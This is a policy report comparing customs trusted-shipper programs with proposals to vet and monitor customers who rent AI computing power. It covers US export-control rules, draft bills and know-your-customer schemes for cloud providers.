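# Trusted-Shipper Programs as a Model for Remote Compute Access: What Carries Over and What Does Not

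## How trusted-shipper programs and rented computing work

In a trusted-shipper program, an authority vets a company's security and then inspects its shipments less often. Customs agencies run these programs, often called trusted-trader programs, for goods that cross a border, and aviation regulators run a related kind for air cargo. Reliable companies get their goods sooner, and inspectors can spend their time on shippers they know less about.

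Some policymakers would like to borrow the design for AI. Many companies that build or use AI systems own few of the chips they need. They depend on remote compute access, which means using chips in someone else's data center over a network, without taking possession of them. The proposal is to vet such customers once and then let them through. (The US Commerce Department already does something like this one step up the chain: its Data Center Validated End User program approves data centers in advance to receive export-controlled chips.)

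US customs has vetted an imaginary company that imports machine parts. A sealed container of its goods is at a foreign port, waiting for a ship. A second imaginary company trains AI models. It has an account with a compute provider, which rents out computing power and has vetted the company. The account gives it access to 1,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). Customs and the provider vetted these companies some time ago and must now decide how closely to check what they do today.

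### The container

The importer belongs to the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), a voluntary program that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started in November 2001. CTPAT had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, and their goods made up over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Importers are the biggest group, but carriers, customs brokers, port operators and some foreign manufacturers can also join.

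The governing statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires an applicant for membership to show a history of moving cargo internationally and to assess its own supply chain against criteria that CBP sets. The applicant then writes a narrative security profile, which DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Customs* describes as an account of the procedures the business follows to meet each criterion. CBP also collects contact and ownership details with the profile. The criteria are mostly mundane. The company needs barriers around its cargo yards, a process for screening new employees, regular tests of its computer networks, written rules for who gets an access badge, and a way of checking its business partners for signs of money laundering.

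CBP runs a background investigation and reviews the paperwork. By statute, this should take no more than 90 days where practicable. A company that passes becomes "certified", or Tier 1. At this stage, CBP has read about the company's security measures but has not yet inspected them.

Next, within about a year, a CBP specialist visits the company's sites, including foreign ones, to check whether its practice matches its profile. A company that passes this check, called validation, moves up to Tier 2. Tier 3 is for companies whose security exceeds the minimum. Higher tiers bring greater benefits. CBP's brochure for prospective members, *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT)* (2014), lists fewer examinations and "front of the line inspections" among them. Members can also get lighter inspection in 45 other countries, by CBP's count, because customs services there recognize the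 validation.

The checks described so far all apply to the company, and a separate set of rules covers the container at the port.

The importer must tell CBP about the shipment before the ship is loaded. GHY's *U.S. Importer Security Filing (ISF)*, a customs broker's guide, lists ten required pieces of information, including the seller, the buyer, the manufacturer, the country of origin and the tariff code of the goods. Eight of the ten are due 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. The other two, where the container was packed and which firm packed it, can follow later, though the regulation as reproduced by Lexaris generally requires them at least 24 hours before arrival in the United States. The shipping line files its own manifest 24 hours before loading, under a requirement the Customs Service laid out in the Federal Register (2002). The Federal Register's *Importer Security Filing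 and Additional Carrier Requirements* (2008) added the vessel's stow plan, which shows where each container sits on board, and status messages on container movements. CBP can therefore compare accounts of the same container from parties with different reasons to report accurately.

A trusted importer must file everything other importers file. It may have to file more, since the statute lets CBP require importers to submit additional cargo information before loading as a condition of Tier 3 status.

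Cummins' *CTPAT Job Aid Seal Security Procedures* (2021) says that members must secure US-bound containers with cable or bolt seals that meet ISO 17712, the international standard for high-security seals, and keep evidence of compliance, such as a laboratory certificate. Altamax's *What are CTPAT Seals*, a commercial page, adds that the seals must show tampering and carry unique markings. A thief with bolt cutters can open a container and put on a new seal, but its number won't match the one on the shipping papers. This check only works if the company controls its unused seals, so CTPAT asks for written procedures for issuing and handling them.

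Once the data is filed, CBP's Automated Targeting System applies a set of rules to each arriving shipment and produces a risk score. Trusted status lowers that score, which generally makes an examination less likely. For a Tier 1 company, the statute caps the reduction at 20 percent of the high-risk threshold. If that threshold were 100 points (an invented figure), certification could take off at most 20, so a container that would otherwise score 130 would still score at least 110, above the threshold. The statute sets no such cap for Tiers 2 and 3, but even a low score doesn't rule out an examination. As GAO notes, officers may examine any shipment for any reason they think necessary.

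CBP therefore inspects members less but never exempts them. It is hard to say how much less, because GAO gives no examination rate. GAO does report that members were involved in about 2,200 of roughly 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain from fiscal year 2020 through 2024, or about 1 percent. Although members account for half the country's imports, this low share is weak evidence that vetting works. Express delivery firms accounted for 81 percent of all incidents, so the total mostly reflects a different kind of traffic. CBP's log of member incidents also leaves out those that field offices found or that members reported themselves. Finally, because CBP opens fewer of members' containers, it will find fewer problems in them.

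CBP must revalidate each member at least once every four years. Between revalidations, it can withdraw some or all benefits from a company whose practices fall below the requirements, and it must suspend or expel a company that knowingly gave false information during validation. The company can appeal, but under the U.S. Code the right to appeal cannot block action for national security.

Practice has been looser than the statute suggests. CBP's guidance calls for an analysis after every incident that involves a member, but GAO found that staff had carried out only 35 in five years. After one air carrier had a seizure of prescription medication in September 2021, CBP recorded that it would not analyze the incident and gave no reason. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and in another 76 between its reinstatement in April 2024 and the end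 of that fiscal year. Carriers move other people's goods, so these incidents do not prove that this one was at fault, but they show that a member can keep its status for two years despite repeated warning signs.

Air cargo layers its checks in much the same way, but more strictly. US airlines must run a known-shipper program for cargo that they load in the country onto passenger aircraft. The federal rule *Acceptance and screening of cargo*, published online in the eCFR, also requires them to ensure that 100 percent of that cargo is screened, including cargo from known shippers. *Cargo Programs*, from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), sets the screening standard at the level for passengers' checked baggage. The known-shipper rule, also in the eCFR, requires the airline to establish the shipper's "validity and integrity", keep known and unknown shippers' cargo apart, and ensure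 that the cargo is screened. The benefit of known-shipper status is access to passenger aircraft, which Alaska Air Cargo's *What is a Known Shipper?* describes as limited to known shippers, with exceptions for very light parcels and a few other cases.

The air rule does allow a certified facility to screen the cargo before it reaches the airline. The airline must verify that the chain of custody is intact before loading the cargo. If it cannot, someone has to screen the cargo again.

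In both systems, each shipment from a trusted company still goes through checks. In customs, trusted status reduces the intensity of the physical examination but leaves the filing, the seal and the risk score in place. A proposal to vet compute customers once and then leave them alone would therefore not follow the CBP or TSA model.

### The cluster

The AI company's rental starts with a contract. Someone who wants a single GPU for an afternoon can usually enter a card number and accept standard terms, but for 1,000 GPUs the two sides normally negotiate. The contract reserves capacity for a period, fixes a price and binds the customer to an acceptable-use policy, a list of things it promises not to do. Once the contract is signed, the provider has a legal name, a billing address, a means of payment and a signature. If the provider makes a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who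 a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, it would naturally do so at this stage. If the company rents through a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk and rents it on, the name on the provider's contract is the reseller's.

Next the provider opens an account, which is the customer's registered identity on the provider's systems, and gives control of it to an administrator at the customer. The administrator can then create logins for employees, contractors and software, and decide what each may do, without asking the provider. The provider's logs will normally show each new login and each change of permissions.

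A person or program needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, to act under the account. Many credentials belong to software, such as scripts that start jobs when no one is present to type a password. The provider's systems check that the credential is valid and has the right permissions. Large customers often use their own sign-on system to check employees instead, and the provider receives only a token confirming the result. The provider records the credential, time and network address of each request.

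A user with the right permissions then requests machines. GPU servers commonly hold eight chips each, so 1,000 GPUs means 125 servers on a fast internal network. In a shared pool, the provider's scheduling software assigns available servers and takes them back afterwards. Under a reserved contract, the customer may keep the same 125 servers for the whole term. The provider records which account had which machines and for how long, because it needs this information to run the pool and charge for it.

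The customer's staff then load their software and data and start a workload, or computing job. The job might be training a model or using an existing one to answer users' queries. The staff can stop the job, change it or start a different one without a new contract or a new request for machines.

How much of this the provider handles depends on what it sells. If it rents out bare machines, the customer controls everything from the operating system up, and the provider looks after the building, power, network and hardware. If it sells a managed service, it also runs the software that queues and launches jobs, so it has job names, start times and error reports. In either case, it collects the operating data it needs to keep the data center running, such as power draw, temperature, hardware faults and network traffic volume. This data may or may not reveal much about the workload.

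The provider may not know everyone who uses the cluster. If the AI company runs a chatbot on some of its GPUs, the provider's chips process questions from members of the public who have no account with the provider. Whoever benefits from the computing is usually called the end user, who may not be the account holder.

The standard unit for metering and billing is the GPU-hour, one chip for one hour. The 1,000-GPU cluster comes to 720,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, or $1.44 million at an assumed price of $2 each. Under a reserved contract, the customer owes that sum whether the chips spend the month training a model, serving a chatbot or sitting idle. The bill records exactly how long the customer had the chips but very little about what the customer did with them.

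Throughout the rental, the provider can remotely disable a credential, freeze the account or shut the machines down, usually within minutes. Customs has no equivalent power over a container in the middle of the ocean.

### The gap between check and use

Both arrangements have a weakness that computer security calls the gap between time of check and time of use. A system checks that a condition holds and then acts on the result, but the condition can change in between.

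In the textbook case, a program with high privileges has to write to a file on a user's behalf. It first checks that the user has the right to change the file with that name, then opens the file with that name and writes to it. In the instant between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a different file, such as the one that holds the system's passwords. The check was correct when the program made it, but the program now writes to a file it never checked. Programmers prevent this by making the check and the use a single step that nothing can interrupt, or by opening the file first and then checking the file they opened.

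A customs validation is also a check on a name. A specialist visits a company, and CBP then gives some credit to every container that arrives under that company's name for up to four years. An importer that brings in ten containers a week will move about 2,080 in that time. This helps explain the other customs controls. The advance filing and the risk score are new checks on the shipment itself, made close to the time of use. The seal covers a shorter gap, the days or weeks between the closing of the doors and arrival, by making any change visible. The air-cargo rule is closest to the programmer's repair because it requires a custody check immediately before loading and a new screening if custody has failed.

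The cluster has several such gaps between approval and use, one inside another. The provider vets the company when they sign the contract, and the company then uses the account for months. The provider's systems check a credential at login, but the session may last for hours. A software key can stay valid until somebody replaces it. A training job may run for weeks, and the staff can change it along the way. Most people do not swap files while a program is running, and most importers ship what they declared, so a gap does not mean that anything has gone wrong. But the old approval is no longer evidence of what is happening now, and anyone who wants to know needs another check.

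### Four things that shipping assumes

Customs can manage its gaps as well as it does because cargo has certain convenient properties. These are so familiar that people can easily overlook how much customs depends on them.

A shipping container is a bounded object with walls, doors and a number, so the filing, the seal and the risk score can all refer to the same thing. Cargo without such a boundary needs its own arrangements. FindLaw's *Bulk and break bulk cargo* reproduces a separate filing rule for goods that travel loose or in individual pieces. CTPAT was plainly designed around containers, since the U.S. Code directs CBP to consider whether importers of noncontainerized cargo could join.

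It also assumes a known custodian. At any moment an identifiable firm has the container, whether the factory, the trucker, the port or the ship. GAO points out that each handover is a chance for a security breach, which is why CTPAT admits carriers, brokers and terminal operators as well as importers. The assumption already has some limits in shipping, because knowing who holds a container is different from knowing who filled it. Air and sea carriers, which carry what others have packed, make up less than 1 percent of members, but GAO attributes 35 and 26 percent of members' incidents to them.

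The contents are also supposed to stay the same once the container is sealed. A description that was true 24 hours before loading will still be true on arrival unless someone has opened the doors, in which case the seal should show it. If the contents could change in transit, the advance filing would be much less useful, because it would describe only what the container held at the time of filing.

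Finally, the programs need a point where inspection is possible. The container stops at a port, where officers have the legal power and the equipment to look inside before the goods move on. Officers can learn most of what they want to know by looking, since drugs and weapons are recognizable. Inspection also delays the importer's goods, and without that delay a company would gain little from the lighter inspection that comes with membership.

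## The case for approving compute customers in advance

Governments and compute providers have a limited number of people who can vet customers. Supporters of advance approval would therefore check a customer thoroughly before its first large rental and less closely afterwards.

A regulator might oversee 30 companies that rent very large clusters and each start one new job a week. Reviewing every job for four hours would take 6,240 hours a year. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The regulator could instead spend 100 hours vetting each company once, or 3,000 hours in total. In 100 hours, an investigator can trace a company's owners, visit its offices and read its security plans, which nobody can do in four. The regulator would know the biggest customers better and still have 3,240 hours left for companies it doesn't know.

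Advance approval only works if few customers rent at that scale and those that do stay for a long time. Long contracts are plausible, because a provider that fills a building with servers for one customer will want a long commitment. The evidence that such customers are few is indirect, since it comes from chip sales. According to the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were for roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs or fewer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, opened an approval program for data centers in 2024 and expected ten applications. But one data center may rent its chips to hundreds of customers, so neither figure is a count of renters.

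The number of customers to vet also depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. BIS measures a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP), and its November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold of 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that passing this threshold takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips but only 223 of the newer B300s. As chips improve, a fixed threshold therefore covers clusters with fewer chips. A program that starts with 30 companies may grow unless the regulator keeps raising the threshold.

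Advance approval can also give companies a reason to spend money on security. BIS made a version of this argument for its own program. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, data centers would meet strict requirements up front, and US exporters could then ship to them under one general authorization instead of many separate licenses. The rewards grew in 2025, when the rules allowed an approved company from a country such as India or Poland to get more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its entire country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). Companies might accept extensive auditing in return for that much computing power.

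The idea has supporters in both American parties. BIS wrote of "preapproved trusted validated end users", and the Biden White House wrote of "highly trusted" status for companies from allied countries. In April 2026, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a bill with an exemption for "trusted United States persons". But all of them had in mind companies that own chips or run data centers. None of the designs below extends the argument to companies that only rent compute.

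### BIS's approved data centers

US exporters need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to many countries. A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign company that BIS has approved in advance to receive specified goods, so its suppliers don't have to apply for a license each time. BIS used to offer this status only in China and India. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a rule that took effect on 2 October 2024, added a separate version for data centers, called Data Center VEU.

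A data center could apply from any country where these chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The host government also had to give the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology.

Much of the application resembled the security profile that an importer writes for CTPAT. The applicant described its physical security, employee access rules, network and suppliers, and disclosed any dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists. Other questions had no real equivalent in shipping. BIS asked for a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented the applicant from giving one, and an account of how much computing power each kind of use required. Cloud providers also had to explain how they managed their customers' identities and access rights.

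Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each application and considered whether to visit the site before deciding. If they approved it, BIS sent a letter listing the permitted goods and the conditions. American suppliers could then send the data center almost any controlled item it needed, apart from missile technology, crime-control goods and a category of military items.

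The data center's duties continued after approval. Every six months it had to send BIS an inventory of the goods it had received, a description of how it was using its computing power, and a list of current customers with an account of what each was doing. It also had to promptly report any material change to the facts in its application, keep the chips at its own approved sites, and let US officials review its records there. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval in whole or in part.

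BIS left the screening of a data center's customers mainly to the conditions in its approval letter. A letter could bar access for people working for countries of concern, or limit how much computing power the data center provided to them. To comply, the data center would in practice have to find out who its customers were, but the rule set no common standard for doing so, and the customers themselves did not apply for anything.

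BIS would also have learned about renters slowly. A company that began renting on 1 January would first appear in the report due on 15 July, 195 days later. If it had stopped renting by then, it might not appear at all, because the rule required a list of current customers.

### The universal and national versions

In January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration left office, BIS split the program in two as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three groups. Hughes Hubbard & Reed describes them as a US-led group with almost unrestrained access to advanced chips, an arms-embargoed group with no access, and a middle group subject to national caps.

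BIS made the split because a single approval of "the data center" would leave it unclear which company the government trusts. As Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains, one company may own a data center, another the chips inside it, and others may guard the site, run its digital security or use the computing power.

Universal VEU status was for companies from the United States and certain allied countries. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, a government notice to exporters, describes it as a single authorization for data centers that own their computing capacity. The holder could build anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, but could put no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside this group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its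 computing power in the United States.

National VEU status was the route for companies from middle-tier countries, and it required an arrangement between their government and the United States. It could allow a company to receive six times its country's cap.

Both kinds of holder accepted a long list of conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published as a supplement to its regulations. Some resembled the mundane requirements of CTPAT. Server areas could have no windows, and data centers needed either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. Under the conditions on ownership, a holder could have no ties to military or intelligence users of concern and had to report Chinese investments above a small threshold.

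An accredited outside assessor had to attest to the data center's cybersecurity every year. The holder also had to account for its chips every six months, including those it had lost, damaged or resold, and keep its compliance records for five years. A company with universal status had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the authorization.

The 2025 conditions were more explicit about customers than the 2024 rule. Holders had to carry out "ongoing monitoring, evaluation, and end user due diligence," keep logs of how customers used their systems, and tell BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement. BIS let data centers decide much of how to check their customers.

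One condition depended on the customer's workload. The operator of an approved data center needed further permission from BIS before training the most advanced kind of AI model for a customer based outside the allied group. The customer could use the same chips to run an existing model without that permission. It could also fine-tune an advanced model (train it a little further for a particular purpose) if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. To apply the rule, the operator needed to know which kind of work was running on its machines and, for fine-tuning, roughly how many operations it took.

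### How the program ended

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Foreign governments disliked how the rule sorted countries into tiers, and chipmakers argued that it might push buyers toward China.

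The AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books, though, until BIS formally repealed it in the November 2026 rule. BIS had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but older chip controls remained in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). The November 2026 rule also introduced licensing for chips that serve certain remote users. In it, BIS said the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new rule removed Data Center VEU but kept the general VEU program, as the National Law Review (2026) reports.

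There is no clear public explanation for removing Data Center VEU in particular. BIS's web page on the new rule, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, presents the changes as formalizing the rescission announced in May 2025 and does not mention the program. The National Law Review summary gives no reason either.

The simplest guess is that BIS removed Data Center VEU because the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten it. BIS could still have restored the October 2024 version, which was more than three months older than that rule. The Commerce Department's complaints in 2025 also fit the country tiers and caps better than they fit the original program, which was voluntary and spared participants' suppliers individual licenses. The repeal therefore doesn't show that advance approval failed, since nobody enforced the rule and it produced very little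 evidence either way.

The Commerce Department was still interested in approving large buyers in advance. In early 2026, it circulated a draft that would have set requirements for chip exports according to the size of the planned cluster. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with pre-authorization and on-site inspections for medium-sized installations. An organization that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would probably have had to negotiate directly with the US government and invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft, and a US official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

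The November 2026 rule does treat some companies more lightly, but based on nationality and supplier reporting. It requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the separate control on data centers that serve restricted companies has no exception for American operators. An American company doesn't have to improve its security to get the five-country exclusion, so the exclusion doesn't create the incentive that makes advance approval attractive.

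### An exemption for providers that deter abuse

The Commerce Department had considered trusting the cloud provider before it created Data Center VEU. In January 2024, it proposed requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing resources over a network, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.

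Under the proposal, a provider could ask for an exemption from these identification requirements if it ran an approved program to deter abuse of its services. The program would have written procedures for recognizing, detecting and responding to warning signs of misuse, and the provider would have to update it as threats changed.

This differs from CTPAT, which excuses nobody from filing. An exempt provider could have skipped the identification program, and the government would have accepted good monitoring of behavior in place of a standard identity check. That makes some sense for cybercrime, the policy's original concern, because a criminal with convincing false papers may still behave like a criminal. It makes less sense for keeping a particular company or government from getting access to the chips, because training a model for a forbidden customer may look exactly like training one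 for anybody else.

The continuing duties fell on the provider. Renters would not have earned trusted status, and most would probably not have known whether their provider was exempt.

Commerce took public comments until April 2024 but did not issue a final rule before the Biden administration ended. None appears to have followed, so the exemption has never been available. Because the November 2026 rule covers foreign data centers, it does not fill the gap. As the National Law Review article on that rule points out, chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule's text does not cover a foreign customer that rents them.

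### Trusted United States persons

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would mainly tighten controls on chip exports to China and other countries of concern, but it would make exports elsewhere easier for trusted companies. A company that qualifies as a trusted United States person could send advanced chips abroad without the licenses that two existing export rules require, as long as the chips didn't go to Hong Kong, Macau or a D:5 country and the company or its subsidiary continued to own and control them.

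The trusted party is therefore an American company that owns chips and operates them abroad, such as a large cloud provider. To qualify, it would need reasonable standards for physical security, cybersecurity and remote access, as well as "robust know-your-customer standards". Entities based in countries of concern could ultimately own no more than 10 percent of it, and it would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The standards would also favor chips from factories that support the revival of American semiconductor manufacturing, a preference that has more to do with industrial policy than with trust.

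An annual audit or attestation would cover the company's security, location limits, ownership and customer checks. Those are real continuing duties, but the bill leaves the details to BIS, including what counts as a robust customer check. An attestation could be little more than a signed statement. The bill also sets no term for trusted status and no procedure for revoking it, though BIS could presumably add both in its regulations.

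The exemption would not cover the November 2026 rule's license requirement for remote access, because it names two existing sections of the export regulations and the rule put that requirement in a new section. If Congress passed the bill in its original form, a trusted American provider would still need a license to supply large amounts of computing power from a foreign data center to a company based in China.

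The Senate bill's sponsors introduced it on 30 April 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a House bill of the same name, with a similar exemption, that January. Neither bill had become law by the time of the November 2026 rule, and both will lapse with the current session if Congress has not passed them by 3 January 2027.

The GAIN AI bill of 2025 used the same idea of a trusted United States person, although its main aim was to give American buyers priority in buying scarce chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense authorization act in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final act.

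### Are these one-time checks?

All these designs carry the risk that a company will pass a check and then change, but for data centers, continuing oversight partly addresses it. Data Center VEU required reports every six months and let officials inspect on site, and the 2025 versions added an annual outside assessment. The Senate bill would require a yearly audit or attestation, and the abuse-deterrence exemption assumed that the provider would keep watching for misuse. As written, some of these duties are stricter than CTPAT's revalidation every four years.

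The objection is much stronger for the companies that rent. If the provider renting 1,000 GPUs to the imaginary AI company had held Data Center VEU status, BIS would have received the company's name and a description of its work twice a year. Nobody would have validated the company's security, and the company would have had no trusted status to lose. BIS could have punished the provider for failing to control its customers, but the provider would largely have decided how well it got to know them.

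This is like vetting the shipping line and asking it to monitor the importers. Carriers' large share of CTPAT incidents suggests some caution. Like a carrier, a data center handles what other people bring to it. It can have excellent guards, careful employees and windowless server rooms while a customer uses its machines for an undeclared purpose.

A government could extend the same duties to large renters. The AI company would apply for approval, describe its security and intended use, list its owners, and report any important change. An outside assessor could visit every year. This would answer much of the objection, and if there are only a few dozen such customers, it might not cost much.

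The harder problem is what to offer compute customers. Approved data centers could skip a slow licensing process, and trusted importers can skip some inspections, but a company that rents computing power usually faces no such delay. The November 2026 rule does delay large customers with headquarters or parent companies in China or another D:5 country, but the U.S. government is least likely to trust those customers in advance.

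## The case for continuous checks by the cloud provider

A customs officer deals with a container for a few hours or days and can't see what the importer does with the goods after they leave the port. A compute provider is involved for much longer, because the customer's jobs run on its machines until the rental ends. Supporters of continuous checks argue that the provider should therefore keep checking its customers for as long as they rent.

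Advance approval needs some reward to persuade renters to accept vetting. Continuous checks avoid this difficulty because a provider can make access to its machines depend on the customer's cooperation.

### A scheme modeled on banking

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed an early, detailed version of this idea in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. US banks have to identify their customers, find out who owns them, watch their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim recommended that compute providers do much the same for customers that use enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models. At the time, American cloud providers were not required to verify those customers' identities.

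Egan and Heim would apply the scheme once a customer's chips perform more than a set total of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. They suggested initially setting this threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. They chose to count FLOP partly because a provider can work out the total from its billing records. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the seconds of use and the share of top speed that the chips actually reach.

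If each of the imaginary AI company's 1,000 GPUs can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40 percent of that, the cluster performs about 10^24 operations in a 30-day month. If the threshold were 10^25 operations (an invented figure), the company would cross it in the tenth month. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which the company would reach in the fifth and eighth months. If the company had not completed the full KYC check by the time it crossed the threshold, the provider would end its access.

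Egan and Heim expect few customers to approach the threshold gradually like this, since the provider usually learns of a large order when it negotiates the contract. They also expect most customers to use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more.

Much depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations. The imaginary cluster of 1,000 GPUs would need about eight years to perform that many, so a company could rent it for years without coming under the scheme. Crossing the threshold also doesn't prove that a customer has trained a very large model. Egan and Heim note that developers may use two to four times as much computing power as the final training run needs, because they also run experiments.

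Above the threshold, the provider would collect roughly what a bank asks of a business, including proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. It would then check this information against government registries. The customer would also explain broadly what it wanted the computing power for. If the customer planned to sublet some of it, the provider would look into the companies taking it.

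So far, the process resembles the vetting of an approved data center, except that it applies to the renter. But Egan and Heim also say the provider should check again if a new contract takes the customer over the threshold, if the customer buys more computing power than its stated project should need, or if its usage stops matching its stated purpose. For example, a company that said it would run a chatbot might appear to be training a new model. These checks would respond to what the customer does, whereas CBP revalidates importers on a schedule.

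The provider would have to report customers to the government for warning signs such as a match with US sanctions or export blacklists, unclear funding, or large flows of data to or from a country of concern. Another suggested sign is a request for much more computing power than developers typically use for today's leading models. That alone is weak evidence of bad intent, since any honest company trying to build the next leading model might make the same request.

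Egan and Heim admit that a provider will find it hard to verify a customer's stated purpose. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential" services that make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. The provider would have to rely on chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are networked, which hint at the kind of work but don't reveal its content.

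A customer could also split a large project among several accounts or providers, as some bank customers split cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. A provider may notice that one company holds several of its accounts, but it can't see a rival's customer list. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information, perhaps with cryptographic methods that let two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. They warn that antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which includes the chip-hour warnings among current options for governments, makes the same point about a customer that one provider has refused.

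The obvious alternative is to lower the threshold. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that several members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, thought the threshold might need to be ten times lower if a customer could split a sensitive project across ten clusters. In the example above, it would fall to 10^24 operations. The imaginary company would cross it in its first month, and so would many other companies with nothing to hide.

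### Four roles for the provider

Egan and Heim later expanded the idea with six co-authors in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024). The paper describes four roles for compute providers: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. It points out that airlines already do similar work for governments when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse to let some passengers board.

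Securing means protecting the building, the machines and the network so that nobody can steal a customer's model or interrupt its work. Providers already do much of this. Heim and colleagues judge that the usual measures can stop opportunistic thieves if the customer also takes care, but cannot stop government-backed hackers.

Record keeping means storing information about customers and their usage, most of which providers already collect for billing. After an incident, investigators could use the records to trace a harmful model to the company that trained it. In many cases, the provider would share the records only if a law or warrant required it.

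Verifying takes more active work because the provider has to compare a customer's claims with its activity. Suppose developers must report any training run above a certain size, and the imaginary AI company says it has none to report because it trained several small models instead of one large one. The provider would check whether the company's usage fits that explanation and could ask for more evidence if it didn't. Heim and colleagues would reserve continuous monitoring for riskier activities and use spot checks for the rest.

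The heaviest enforcement penalty is closing the customer's account. The provider could also stop one suspicious job, reduce the number of chips available to the customer, or refuse a large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification. A government might order a cutoff because of intelligence the provider has never seen, and a violation the provider finds might lead to a fine instead of a cutoff.

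To find out how much of this was feasible, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and drew on six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They concluded that a customer could fake much of the identifying information that providers collect, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing records of which hardware it used and for how many hours.

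Providers did not normally inspect their customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues therefore rate closing an account as highly feasible, but say providers cannot currently block a particular model without looking inside the customer's work. They hope new hardware features will let customers prove facts about a job without revealing the rest of it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring the content of customers' work on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with such techniques.

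The proof a GPU customer must provide today depends largely on its cloud provider. The United States never finalized its rule on identifying foreign cloud customers. According to Tang and Tran, controls on access to the most advanced chips rely mainly on providers' discretion and evolving compliance norms. A customer that one provider questions closely might get the same chips from another with little more than a contract and a way to pay.

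### Cutting off a customer

Much of the case for continuous checks comes from the difference between selling chips and renting them out. When an American company sells chips abroad, export officials have to decide whether to allow the sale before the chips leave. They can't recall the chips later, and the buyer can combine several small purchases into a large cluster. A renter, as Egan and Heim point out, gets computing power only while the provider supplies it, and the provider meters how much the renter uses.

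If the imaginary AI company bought its 1,000 GPUs and ran them continuously for five years, it would get 43.8 million GPU-hours. If it rented them and the provider cut it off after one month, it would get 720,000, less than 2 percent as many.

Renting also gives a regulator more choices. Egan and Heim argue that a Chinese company's use of a few advanced chips would not in itself be a strategic concern. A provider could therefore let the company run small jobs but refuse it a large cluster. For this reason, they oppose a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud computing. They also think a ban would reduce US companies' business and encourage China to build its own capacity.

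A change in US policy in January 2026 made the contrast between chip sales and cloud access clearer. BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case. The license conditions in the Federal Register require the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Tang and Tran doubt that US officials can enforce such conditions in China, where a buyer can move the chips and shell companies can hide the real users. They write that a cloud provider, by contrast, can "in principle, adjust or revoke access in real time".

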